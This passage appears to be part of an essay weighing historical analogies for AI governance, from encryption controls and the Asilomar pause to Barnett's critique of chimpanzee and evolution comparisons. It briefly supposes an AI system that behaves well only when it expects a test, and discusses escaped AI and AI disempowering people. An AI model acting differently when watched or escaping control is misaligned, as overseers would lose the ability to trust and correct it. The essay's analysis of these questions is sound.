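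Encryption is a closer match for controlling AI models that anyone can download. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but determined foreign users got it anyway. American software companies lost sales, and the weakened versions made for export left security holes that lasted for decades. The government dismantled most of the controls within a few years after a 1996 report criticized them.

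Vermeer therefore warns against relying on controls over software or trained models. Controls on encryption failed because a digital file can cross a border in seconds, and the same is true of AI software and models. But a good programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, while training a leading AI model takes a great deal of money and many chips. Encryption is a good guide to what happens after a company releases a model, but a worse guide to whether governments could stop the company from training it.

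### Can researchers pause?

Researchers in both genetic engineering and AI have warned about their own work. The pause in genetic engineering research before the Asilomar conference suggests that AI researchers could also agree to stop, write rules and resume. But when a public letter called for a pause in AI development in 2023, even many of its signatories ignored it, according to Vermeer.

Vermeer compares the Asilomar pause with a later failure in the same field. The biologists of 1974 were a fairly small group discussing a narrow technical danger. When CRISPR made it possible to edit human embryos, scientists again called for restraint, but more people had a stake, there was more money to make, and the disagreement was about ethics as well as safety. A Chinese scientist went ahead in 2018, and some colleagues who knew did not stop him. AI is more like embryo editing in all of these respects,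 so people who cite genetic engineering as proof that a pause would work are relying on Asilomar and leaving out the closer precedent.

Vermeer also says that genetic engineering, unlike AI, did not have both civilian and military uses. This is hard to accept because the Soviet biological weapons programme used genetic engineering techniques, though he treats biological weapons as a separate subject.

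*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* objects to comparisons with biology more generally. Countries have mandatory standards for reporting disease, well-known bodies that receive the reports, and clear rules for handling dangerous microbes, while AI has little that is comparable. This is a good argument against assuming that existing institutions will cope with AI, but a weaker argument that they never could, since biologists also had no rules for recombinant DNA before they wrote them. One reader of the essay pointed out that a difference between two things can undermine one conclusion drawn from an analogy without affecting another.

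The safety record of gene cloning is also poor evidence that escaped AI would be harmless. Laboratory bacteria did badly outside the laboratory, whereas AI developers want their models to work well on other people's computers.

### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

People compare AI with many things besides earlier technologies. One analyst examined seven popular analogies and found that each fits AI in some ways, but that no precedent comes close to matching it on the fifty or more features that matter for governing it.

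| Comparison | A resemblance | A difference |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens | AI may reason very differently from people | People build AI and train it on human writing |
| The brain | Larger networks tend to be more capable | Engineers can read and edit every connection in an AI model |
| Climate change | One country's restraint benefits all the others | Scientists agree much more about the climate |
| Electricity | Nearly every industry can use it | Engineers understood electricity when they installed it |
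| The Industrial Revolution | Machines take over work from people | AI might also take over decisions |
| The neocortex, the brain's outer layer | A powerful new part might serve older goals | You own your brain, but a company owns the AI |
| Nuclear fission | It could cause a catastrophe | A bomb has no intelligence and can't improve itself |

In *Against most AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) argues that comparisons like these provide almost no evidence about how real AI systems behave, and that people choose them for the image they evoke. His best example is a comparison, repeated by Ajeya Cotra, between training AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off your face as an adult. Barnett asks why she chose these animals rather than a golden retriever.

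He accepts that the chimpanzee example shows a well-raised creature can turn on its owner. It doesn't show that this is likely. Showing that would require explaining why chimpanzees and retrievers turn out differently. Part of the explanation is that people bred dogs, but not chimpanzees, for friendliness over thousands of years. AI developers also select for friendly behaviour, which supports the comparison with retrievers. But a breeder can watch a dog for its whole life, while a capable AI system might behave well only when it expects a test. Settling the question requires evidence about AI training, and that evidence would make the animal comparisons largely unnecessary.

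Barnett makes a similar complaint about the analogy with evolution. Some people argue that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans who don't care about maximising it, so training an AI for one goal could produce a system with another. Barnett asks why they don't compare AI training with how a person learns within one lifetime.

Barnett expected AI systems that share human concepts, work alongside people and improve gradually, and he called this "a straightforward extrapolation of current trends". A commenter replied that such an extrapolation also depends on intuition and hidden comparisons, and that someone who uses an analogy at least shows where the argument comes from. The reply is fair, because Barnett gave no model and few testable predictions. It is a good reason to state assumptions openly, but it doesn't make the chimpanzee analogy better evidence.

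### Is AI an exception to history?

If every comparison is flawed, people may conclude that AI is unlike anything before and that history doesn't apply. A critic writing in 2026 thought that arguments that AI threatens human survival depended mostly on this belief. Suppose someone argues that people could probably control AI because rulers have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years. The usual answer is that slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, whereas a superintelligence would be far more capable and more alien. If someone objects that a shortage of chips will hold AI back, the answer is that a clever enough system will find a way round it.

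The critic objects that such answers are always available. They concern a future system that nobody can observe, and anyone can suppose it is intelligent enough to overcome any obstacle. Evidence from today's AI doesn't count against them because today's AI isn't superintelligent. The critic thinks this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk of catastrophe at 1% or at 50%.

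The critic also thinks abstract arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record. Russian revolutionaries argued intensely about the working class and the laws of history, but missed factors that now look far more important for economic development, such as the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. Historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so people should be even less confident about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

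One reader replied that the history of older tools can't answer some questions about AI. That history may be a good guide to how fast companies will adopt AI. But electricity, television and telephones couldn't do mental work, so the fact that they never automated all of it is hardly a reason to think AI won't. The reader also saw no good alternative to abstract reasoning about whether powerful AI could disempower people, but accepted that such reasoning can easily go wrong.

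The reply is right about the older tools. Their record depended on people still having to do the thinking, and AI may change that. This makes the old record uninformative, but it doesn't show that AI will automate everything, let alone that it will be dangerous. The record of coerced populations is also less reassuring than the critic's example makes it look, since enslaved people in Haiti defeated their rulers and founded a state in 1804.

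The belief that AI is different can sometimes be tested against evidence. The critic wrote that current systems showed no sign of improving themselves. METR later judged, tentatively, that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. People can measure that effect, and it could turn out to be small.

Like forecasts of superintelligence, Frisch and Peierls's description of the atomic bomb predicted something unprecedented. But they explained how the bomb would work and gave numbers, so Chadwick could tell from a measurement that their estimate of the uranium needed was too low. Few arguments about superintelligence contain a number that anyone can check by measurement.
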